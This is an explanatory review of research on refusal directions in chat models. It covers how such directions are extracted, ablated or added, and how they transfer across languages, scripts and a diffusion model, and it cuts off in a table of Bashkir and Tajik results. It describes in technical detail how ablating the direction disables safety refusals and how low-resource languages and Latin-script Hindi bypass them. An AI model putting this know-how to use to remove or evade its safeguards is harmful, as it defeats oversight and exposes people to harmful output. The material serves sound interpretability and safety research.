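# Refusal representations across languages and modalities

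## What a refusal direction is, and how other languages and inputs reach it

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for harmful help. These refusals usually open with a stock phrase, such as an apology. Much of this behaviour depends on a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, which researchers call a refusal direction. Removing it while the model runs makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

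Researchers first showed this with English text. The same models accept requests in dozens of languages, and many newer ones also accept pictures, recorded speech and video. Refusal is often less reliable outside English text, and it is an open question whether the direction found in English plays any role when the request is in Thai or in a photograph. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect, and mostly from models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot make the same measurements on closed commercial systems.

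### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction for a token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the correction to what was already there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the sizes for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta: 32, 40 or 80 layers, and vectors of 4,096, 5,120 or 8,192 numbers. The length of the vector stays the same from the first layer to the last. With h for the vector of token i after layer j, the rule is

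h_i(j) = h_i(j−1) + f_j( h_1(j−1), …, h_i(j−1) )

where f_j is the correction that layer j computes. The vector of one token at one layer is an activation. The running total that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token of the reply comes from those probabilities.

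Every layer attends to earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole request. Chat models also wrap each request in a template, which puts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's last word and the start of the reply. Researchers call these the post-instruction tokens, and most studies of refusal measure activations there.

### Difference in means

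The usual recipe for a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At a given layer and token position they averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

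r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) over t in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(t) over t in B

Here x(t) is the activation on prompt t, H is the set of harmful prompts, and B is the set of harmless (benign) prompts. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

Each combination of layer and post-instruction token yields a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further prompts and chose as the refusal direction the one that best stopped refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate two groups of activations, and use its weights as the direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) uses this method as a baseline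 alongside difference in means.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 5) and (−1, 3). The averages are (4, 4) and (0, 4). Their difference is r = (4, 0), which normalizes to r̂ = (1, 0). The horizontal axis separates the groups, and the vertical axis stands for everything else the activation encodes, such as topic or grammar.

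Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vector x = (3, 4) has length 5 and a component of 3 along r̂, so its cosine with r̂ is 3/5, or 0.6. Halving x to (1.5, 2) leaves the cosine at 0.6 but reduces the component along r̂ to 1.5. Turning x to (0, 5) leaves its length unchanged but reduces the cosine to 0. A refusal signal can therefore weaken by shrinking or by turning, and cosine similarity reflects only the turning. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even a small cosine can be well above chance.

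### Removing the direction and adding it

A difference between averages proves little by itself, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in vocabulary and subject, and those differences also affect the averages. Two causal tests made the refusal direction interesting.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the dot product, the amount of x that points along r̂. For x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0) it is 3, so x′ = (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4), with the second coordinate unchanged. In this example the result equals the harmless average. In a real model the harmless average can be nonzero along r̂, so ablation erases the signal without necessarily setting it to its ordinary harmless value.

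Addition pushes the activation along the direction instead:

x′ = x + αr̂

With α = 2, the same x becomes (5, 4). α sets the strength, and Arditi and colleagues in effect used the full length of r. Strengths are hard to compare across models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used α = 100 on Google's Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 on Llama-3-8B.

The standard procedure ablates the direction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could write an erased component back in. It adds the direction at only one layer, because the residual stream carries the added component to later layers. Both operations are forms of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. If ablation stops refusal, then refusal depends on the direction, and if addition makes the model refuse a harmless request, then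 the direction is enough to produce refusal.

### What the English experiments found

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful English instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests from Alpaca. For example, Gemma 7B said it could not provide the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

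The ablation's effect sometimes depended on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The team built the ablation permanently into the weights and tested the edited models on a second benchmark, HarmBench. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with the default one. The system prompt made almost no difference for Qwen 7B, a model from Alibaba.

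Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that refusal has more than one dimension. They searched for directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until it passed both causal tests with few side effects. They found cones of working directions. Each cone is built from perpendicular basis vectors, and any mixture of these with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also showed that two perpendicular directions need not act independently, because later layers can mix their effects.

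Joad and colleagues took 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and computed a direction for each by difference in means. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had a similar effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. Ablating them showed clearer differences. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond their abilities.

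If two directions with a cosine of 0.5 can have the same effect on behaviour, then the fact that a Chinese direction works on German prompts does not by itself show that the model uses one direction for both languages.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Difference in means contrasts harmful with harmless prompts. A well-trained English-speaking model also refuses the harmful ones, so the contrast cannot show whether it has captured harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two properties in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2).

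When the team deleted the post-instruction tokens, the models refused less, although the request itself was unchanged. Refusal of AdvBench prompts, a standard set of harmful instructions, fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models. The team then compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, looking at prompts the models got wrong. Harmful prompts that a model answered were closer to other harmful prompts at the end of the request, but closer to answered harmless prompts at the end of the template. Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused showed the reverse, starting closer to other harmless prompts and ending closer to refused harmful ones. The activations seemed to group prompts first by harmfulness and, a few tokens later, by whether the model would refuse them.

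The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. On Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction to harmless prompts could make Llama-3 refuse. The refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction at its best layer and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama-2 and Qwen2.

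A low cosine between vectors read at different token positions is not conclusive, since positions can differ for other reasons. Better evidence comes from a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A prompt that seems more harmful should therefore produce "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts did flip answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place, and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". The refusal direction thus behaved like a signal for declining, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it carries a judgement about harm.

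They found the same split in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens that an optimiser finds) and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal, and sometimes left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A translated request could plausibly resemble either case.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Knowing without Acting*. They switched off the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that refusal most depended on, then trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in what remained, which gave a "recognition axis". A second probe isolated what those heads contribute on harmful prompts beyond what they contribute on harmless ones, which gave an "execution axis". In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and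 Qwen2.5-7B, the two axes were strongly opposed in early layers, with a cosine near −0.9, but in deep layers their cosine approached that of random vectors. These values can't be compared directly with the 0.1 reported by Zhao and colleagues because the two teams built their directions differently.

The behavioural results are less uniform than the geometry. When the team added the recognition axis while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, Llama took a harmful reading in 42% of cases but refused in fewer than one in ten of those, usually writing something dark with a warning attached. Mistral and Qwen took a harmful reading in 74% and 96% of cases, and refused more than 93% of the time when they did. In a further experiment, amplified recognition produced no refusals, but this is weaker evidence that the two are distinct because the team had already disabled the heads that refusal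 depends on. On balance, recognition and refusal do look distinct, but how closely they are connected depends on the model.

Researchers in this literature use terms inconsistently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, and Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, both average the model's activations near the end of the prompt and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Wang and colleagues call the result a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction. The methods differ only in that Wang and colleagues first discard harmful prompts that the model shows no tendency to refuse, which ties their vector more closely to refusal. If Zhao and colleagues are right about token positions, a vector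 read at the end of the template mostly represents refusal, whatever it is called.

### Why languages might share a direction

Several experiments suggest that models do not keep a separate region of activation space for each language. The architecture would allow them to, and a refusal direction found in French would then not represent refusal in Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into tokens to earlier layers. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent appeared. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became much more probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that the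 middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation that the model literally translates through English, which makes up 89.7% of its training text.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to natural text and more models. They compared activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. Activations for translations were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, a model with no dominant training language. In Baichuan-2, which is trained mainly on Chinese, the pivot was Chinese. They also took the difference between the activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while Llama-3 continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the sentiment of the output about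 as well as using the equivalent words in the text's own language.

That experiment is the closest precedent for carrying a refusal direction across languages, and it uses the same operation. Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide further support using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *LangFIR* (2026) summarises their work as showing that information about a concept can be separated from information about its language in the middle layers.

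There is reason to doubt that everything passes through English, though the evidence doesn't count against shared meaning in the middle layers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations and got different results. The raw logit lens favoured English, while a method that asks which language's cluster an activation lies nearest to gave English less weight and the language of the task more. A method that converts activations into words will partly reflect whichever words are easiest to reach. English was also a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and Apertus, two models with broader multilingual abilities than Llama-2.

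The degree of sharing also varies by language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, activations for languages with plentiful training data resemble those for English more than activations for other languages do.

Wang and colleagues drew two hypotheses about refusal from this kind of evidence. The weaker one is that a refusal direction from English works in other languages, and the stronger one is that a direction from any language the model handles well works too. But sentiment and word meaning are part of a text's content, while refusal is a decision about how to reply, which seems to form late in the prompt. The hub experiments make it plausible that languages share a representation of harm, but separate tests are needed to show whether they also share the step from harm to refusal.

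### How pictures and sound enter the same stream

Most models that accept images or audio are text models with added components. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches, and an encoder, usually a separate network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors. A connecting module converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. They then enter the residual stream as "image tokens", in sequence with any text tokens, and pass through the same layers. Audio-language models process segments of sound in much the same way. In a system that transcribes speech first, by contrast, the language model receives only text.

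An image token's activation has as many numbers as a text token's, so researchers can compute a refusal direction from text and add it to or subtract it from the activations on a picture. The post-instruction tokens still come after the picture and the words, so researchers can also take measurements in the usual place.

Matching length does not guarantee matching meaning. Wu and colleagues tested for matching meaning with 1,000 photographs and their captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. Activations for an image were closer to those for its own caption than to those for other captions, although neither model's training explicitly rewards this. When they gave LLaVA plain patches of colour, the nearest vocabulary item in the intermediate layers was the right colour word a little over 20% of the time at best, which is still far above chance for a vocabulary of many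 thousands. They found a similar match between sound clips and text labels in SALMONN, an audio-language model. Replacing the activations of a coloured patch with a vector built from another colour's name could also change the colour named in Chameleon's output.

These results show that pictures and sounds can reach the region where a text model represents their meaning. However, the tests used colours, captions and sounds such as a quacking duck, not harmful requests. They don't show whether a dangerous request in a picture would be represented there strongly enough to trigger refusal, particularly in a language model that learned to refuse mostly from text.

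### The puzzle

Models sometimes answer a request in Swahili, in an image or in speech that they refuse in English text. This should not happen if translations of a sentence land near one another in the middle layers, and pictures and sounds land near their descriptions. Yong and colleagues, who drew harmful answers from translated AdvBench prompts in 2023, were among the first to report the problem for languages, as were Deng and colleagues at about the same time. Aziz and colleagues found that three newer open models refused, on average, 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, meaning those with under 0.1% of the pages in the web archive Common Crawl. They point out that a model's output does not show which of two failures occurred. The activations may not mark the request as harmful, or they may mark it and the refusal still does not follow.

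## The case that languages share one refusal direction

Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) make the boldest claim for sharing. They argue that a chat model has essentially one refusal direction, which can be extracted from any "safety-aligned" language, meaning one in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. On their account, harmful requests get through in some languages because the model separates them poorly from harmless ones there, not because those languages have their own refusal mechanism.

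The hypothesis that a refusal direction found in English transfers to other languages is weaker than the hypothesis that all languages share one direction, and the two require different experiments. To test the weaker one, researchers compute a direction from English prompts and ablate it while the model responds in other languages. If the model then stops refusing in Thai, its Thai refusals depended on something that can also be found using English prompts. Thai prompts might not yield the same direction, however. The average difference in activations between harmful and harmless Thai prompts could consist mostly of features specific to Thai, and ablating it would then leave English refusals intact. The stronger hypothesis predicts that ablating the Thai direction stops refusals in English and also in Korean, a test in which English is neither the source nor the target.

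### The PolyRefuse prompts

To run these tests, Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset. They took the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used, whose harmful requests came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and used Google Translate to translate them into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Including English, the dataset covers 14 languages from seven families, written in seven scripts. Each language has the same requests, so a model can't look safer in one language because the requests there are milder.

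Poor translation could still distort the comparison. To check, the team translated the harmful test prompts back into English and used a sentence-similarity model to measure how close their meaning was to the originals. Dutch scored 91.4 out of 100, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. The Yoruba prompts evidently lost more of their meaning, either in the translation into Yoruba or in the translation back.

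For each language, the team drew 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute candidate directions, and used validation sets of 32 prompts to choose among those directions. The test set contained another 572 harmful prompts, which the models answered in the language of the prompt. The team translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard, an open moderation model, to classify each one as a refusal or as compliance. The compliance rates before any intervention were as follows.

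| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
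| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is an outlier on all three models. Results for the other languages depend heavily on the model. Korean, for example, is a weak spot for Llama but only a minor one for Gemma. The team flagged non-refusal rates above 10% as a concern, but still counted German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned for Qwen, which exceeds 10% in all three. In practice, the safety-aligned languages are those in which a model refuses roughly 80% or more of harmful requests.

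The compliance rates after ablation also somewhat overstate how much harmful material the models produced, because some replies counted as compliance are harmless. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked Gemma in Korean for a social media campaign that would shame overweight people. Gemma refused. After ablation, it wrote a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. The team says such replies make up a fairly small share of the total.

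### Scoring refusal and choosing a direction

Writing and judging a full reply for every candidate direction would take a long time. The team used a shortcut from Arditi and colleagues that looks only at the first token of the reply. For each model and language, they collected the opening tokens that were common in replies to harmful prompts and distinctive of them, such as "I" in English, "Ich" in German and "我" in Chinese. The refusal score is

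score = log( Σ p(t) over t in R ) − log( Σ p(t) over t not in R )

where p(t) is the probability that the reply starts with token t, and R is the set of refusal tokens. If the refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 0.5 it is 0, and at 0.1 it is about −2.2.

Before averaging any activations, the team discarded harmful prompts with a negative score, leaving only those where a refusal was at least as likely as not. They then picked the candidate direction whose ablation lowered the score most on the validation prompts. They excluded candidates that changed the first-token distribution too much, with a limit of 0.2 on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

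This selection matters because not every difference between harmful and harmless prompts has the same effect when ablated. On Llama-3.1-8B in English, ablating the chosen direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (68.5 to 68.0). When the team ablated a rejected candidate from layer 12, the model still refused everything. Ablating another, from layer 3, lowered refusal only to 55% and reduced the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 52.4 to 32.8. These checks covered only English, so ablation could still damage answers in Thai or Arabic more than in English.

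### Ablating the English direction

The test of the weaker hypothesis covered Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of several sizes. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in every language on every model, and in the safety-aligned languages refusal largely disappeared. This held for Qwen2.5-14B and for Gemma-2-9B, which before ablation had complied with fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. The effect did not seem to depend on script or language family.

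Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reran the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B and again found that the English direction worked well in other languages. She reused the original code with modifications, so this is more a check of the original result than independent confirmation.

Yoruba is the informative exception. On Gemma, ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, which means refusals fell from 43% to 13%. Most of the model's Yoruba refusals therefore depended on the English direction. This fits a single mechanism that Yoruba requests trigger less often, and is hard to explain by a separate Yoruba mechanism.

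### Directions from other languages

For the stronger hypothesis, the team computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each of them on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Whichever language supplied the direction, compliance in the safety-aligned languages came close to 90% or exceeded it. In Yoruba on Gemma it rose from about 58% to over 90%, slightly further than with the English direction. (The paper's baseline for Gemma in Yoruba varies between 56.6% and 58%.)

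These results support a shared direction more strongly than the English ones do. A direction measured on Thai prompts stops refusals in German, so the two languages must share something that can be found without English prompts. English could still be an intermediary inside the model. If the middle layers represent every request in a form close to English, as Wendler and colleagues suggested, even Thai prompts would yield an English-like direction.

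In further tests, directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Llama-3.1-8B had complied with a quarter or more of the harmful requests in Japanese and Korean, so a direction can work even if it comes from a language in which the model refuses only some of the time. The direction from Yoruba transferred poorly on Llama and Qwen but better on Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. The language is the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from how each model handles it.

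Directions measured in other languages suppress refusals in Yoruba, but the direction measured in Yoruba has little effect in other languages, plausibly because it is a poor measurement. When a model seldom refuses, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts contains little of the refusal signal relative to everything else. Llama's refusal tokens are weak evidence for this explanation. The token the team found for its Yoruba refusals was "I", the same as in English, which may mean that the model often switched to English to refuse.

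### Adding the direction

Ablation is informative only for prompts that the model already refuses. To test the others, the team added refusal directions from English, German and Thai while the models processed the harmful test prompts. Compliance fell to around 0% in most languages on all three models.

The strength of this evidence depends on each model's baseline compliance rate. Gemma complied with between 0.4% and 7.9% of requests outside Yoruba, so a fall to 0% there could show only a small effect. Qwen is a better test because its baselines were roughly 9 to 23% in the same languages, and a direction from another language reduced most of them to 0%.

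The effect was weaker in Yoruba. Adding the English direction on Gemma lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%, and the German and Thai directions left compliance at a similar level, although the pattern varied by model. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where the model has no safety alignment. This seems too strong for Gemma, because the team used the same English direction to move its refusal rate in Yoruba from about 43% down to 13% or up to 72%.

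The team added directions only to harmful prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues had also tried harmless ones. PolyRefuse has harmless prompts in all 14 languages, but the team used them to compute the directions. The team therefore did not test whether a Thai direction would make a model refuse a harmless German question, such as one about yoga. That test would help show whether the direction is sufficient for refusal or only tips the model toward refusing requests that already look suspicious.

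### Are the directions parallel?

The proposed explanation for these results is that refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel. The team first plotted activations for English alongside other languages using principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two axes along which it varies most. Languages occupied different regions of the plot, but the direction from the harmless cluster to the harmful one was similar in each. Such plots can mislead, since two vectors that look parallel in two dimensions may diverge in the thousands of dimensions the plot omits. The arrows in the figures are also only illustrative, according to the paper.

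A stricter comparison used cosine similarity in the full space. For each pair of languages, the team compared the refusal direction of one with the difference in means of the other at every layer and post-instruction token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was consistently high at the layer and token the refusal direction came from, and it peaked near layer 12. It peaked around layers 15 to 19 for Qwen and layers 19 to 23 for Gemma.

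A short calculation shows why parallel directions would transfer, and how parallel they need to be. Let e be the English direction and g the German one, both of length 1, with cosine c. Ablating e changes g to

g′ = g − e(eᵀg) = g − c·e

and the length of what remains is √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.9, ablating the English direction leaves 44% of the German one. With 0.7 it leaves 71%, and with 0.5 it leaves 87%. If the cosines are very high, then parallelism by itself explains why refusal collapses. If they are moderate, most of the German direction survives ablation and refusal should survive too, unless it depends mainly on the part that the two languages share. The English experiments of Joad and colleagues, in which directions with cosines of about 0.5 had similar effects, make that second possibility a real one.

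The directions may align partly because of where they were measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five post-instruction tokens are the same in all 14 languages. They consist of a marker that ends the user's turn, a header containing the word "assistant", and a line break. The most effective directions came from the first and last of these tokens. So the team compared activations at identical tokens, at a point where the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. Alignment at that point is what matters for behaviour, but it doesn't show that harmful Thai and German words have parallel representations earlier in the prompt.

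### The same pattern in a diffusion language model

All the models so far write their replies from left to right. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for a refusal direction in masked diffusion models. These models start with a reply made up entirely of blanks and fill them in over a series of passes, called denoising steps, handling many positions in parallel. Each token can also attend to the tokens after it, so even the template tokens before the user's request can carry information about it, which is impossible in a left-to-right model.

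The method was much the same as for PolyRefuse, except that the team ablated the direction at every denoising step as well as at every layer and token. They tested the ablated model on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench. They measured the share of replies that contained a stock refusal phrase and the share that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated as safe.

On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, ablation reduced the share of replies with refusal phrases from 97% to 0% and the share of safe replies from 99% to 16%. Ablating a direction measured at the opening template tokens, before the request, worked almost as well, reducing the shares to 4% and 19%. A third model, MMaDA-8B, used refusal phrases in only 26% of its replies before ablation, and the effect was smaller.

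Shnaidman and colleagues also varied where and when they ablated. Ablating during the first few denoising steps produced most of the effect. Ablating only on prompt tokens preserved much of it, while ablating only on reply tokens had almost no effect. Ablating layers 9 to 24 worked nearly as well as ablating all layers, but ablating layers 1 to 16 had little effect. Refusal in this model appears to depend on how its middle and later layers represent the request, before much of the reply exists.

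LLaDA's training data is mainly English, Chinese and code, so the team tested transfer between English and Chinese both ways, using the translation model NLLB-200. Ablating the English direction on Chinese prompts reduced refusal phrases from 97% to 1% and safe replies from 99% to 31%. Ablating the Chinese direction on English prompts reduced refusal phrases from 86% to 3% and safe replies from 100% to 9%. The starting values in the second test look wrong, because the same model scored 97% and 99% on the same English prompts in the main experiment. The two tests' starting values may have been swapped, but all of them are high, so the conclusion holds either way.

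The list of refusal phrases is entirely in English, so the Llama Guard figures are a better guide for Chinese prompts. By that measure, using the English direction to disable refusals left 31% of replies to Chinese prompts safe, so transfer from English to Chinese was strong but incomplete. On English prompts, the Chinese direction left 9% of replies safe, compared with 16% for the English direction. A seven-point gap means little with 100 prompts, but the Chinese direction was no worse than the English one at disabling English refusals.

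The team also applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found mostly Chinese characters, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. If that reading is right, a shared refusal direction doesn't have to be based on English. But Bayazit and colleagues showed that the logit lens favours words that are easy to reach, so this evidence is only suggestive.

When Shnaidman and colleagues moved the LLaDA direction to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, it had no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that refusal representations depend on the architecture. A simpler explanation is that there is no reason to expect the same coordinates to have the same meaning in two separately trained models. A direction moved between two left-to-right models might fail just as completely, but they did not run that comparison.

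The diffusion results are useful independent confirmation of sharing across languages, since they come from a different team using a different translator and a different kind of model. However, they cover an easy case, because English and Chinese are the two languages the model handles best.

### What the PolyRefuse design leaves open

The requests in PolyRefuse were all translated from English. None refers to local laws, slang or conflicts, and each is written in a single language and its usual script, although people often mix languages or use other scripts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) kept the requests the same and varied how they were written. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the harmful requests in ordinary Hindi, but 99% when the Hindi was spelled in Latin letters. For Aya-Expanse-8B in Korean, the rates were 14% and 98%. Some of those replies may reflect confusion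 more than willingness, because the benchmark counts anything other than a refusal as a success. Even so, good transfer between clean translations is weak evidence that refusal transfers to text like this.

The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and phrasing, and translation carries those differences into every language. Two languages could have similar difference-in-means vectors partly because both contrast hacking and weapons with recipes and grammar questions. This objection weakens the ablation results less than the cosine similarities, because ablating a direction that encoded only topic probably wouldn't stop refusals.

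Another weakness is that the evidence covers few low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues write that transfer seems independent of how much data a language has, and they list Polish, Thai and Yoruba in a footnote as mid- and low-resource languages. Ivanova objects that only Yoruba is unambiguously low-resource. On a standard scale from 0 (least resourced) to 5, Polish is in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2. The claim that transfer doesn't depend on data therefore rests largely on Yoruba, where transfer works least well. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data, and Ivanova's tests on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik suggest that this caution was justified.

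Removing unrefused prompts also limits what the directions can represent. This hardly matters in English, because the models refuse nearly every prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B refused only about 17% of the Yoruba test prompts, so its Yoruba direction comes from an unusual minority of requests. The experiments thus establish that when these models refuse in different languages, they largely depend on the same direction. They are much less informative about requests that the models answer. Experiments that add a direction also cover those requests, but they supply the refusal signal from outside. If the model then refuses, this shows that its later layers can act on the signal in that language, but it doesn't explain why the request itself didn't produce enough of it.

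## The case that sharing depends on the language

Yoruba was the only PolyRefuse language in which the tested models answered most harmful requests, and transfer worked least well there. Two papers from 2026 tested more languages in which models seldom refuse. Ivanova repeated the transfer experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and concluded that a direction transfers only if it comes from a language in which the model already refuses fairly often. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared activations in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with those in English, and concluded that models have no universal representation of harm. Only Ivanova intervened in the model, so the two conclusions need to be checked separately.

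### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova picked languages whose machine translations she could check herself, at least indirectly. Belarusian is close to Russian, and Tajik is close to Persian. Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, was harder to check, and she has the least confidence in those translations. On the resource scale from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba.

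She tested only Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, it complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. She calls Belarusian partially aligned and the last three strongly misaligned. Belarusian may be partially aligned because it shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B refuses as often in Russian as in English.

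Ivanova computed a direction from each of English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and ablated each one while the model answered harmful prompts in all four languages. The raw results are easy to misread. With the Tajik direction ablated, the model complied with 92.0% of Tajik requests, which looks like a successful attack until one notices that it complied with 92.0% beforehand. When compliance starts near 100%, even a perfect ablation can barely raise it. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divided the change by the largest rise that was possible:

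Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed every refusal, and 0 means that it removed none. On Bashkir prompts, Δ for the English direction is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121, or 0.81. For the Belarusian direction it is 0.016 / 0.121, or 0.13, and for Bashkir's own direction it is (0.722 − 0.879) / 0.121, or −1.30. The model initially refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests. Ablating the English direction removed about 56 of those refusals and ablating the Belarusian direction removed about 9, but ablating the Bashkir direction added about 90.

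The table below shows compliance after each ablation, with Δ in parentheses.

| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
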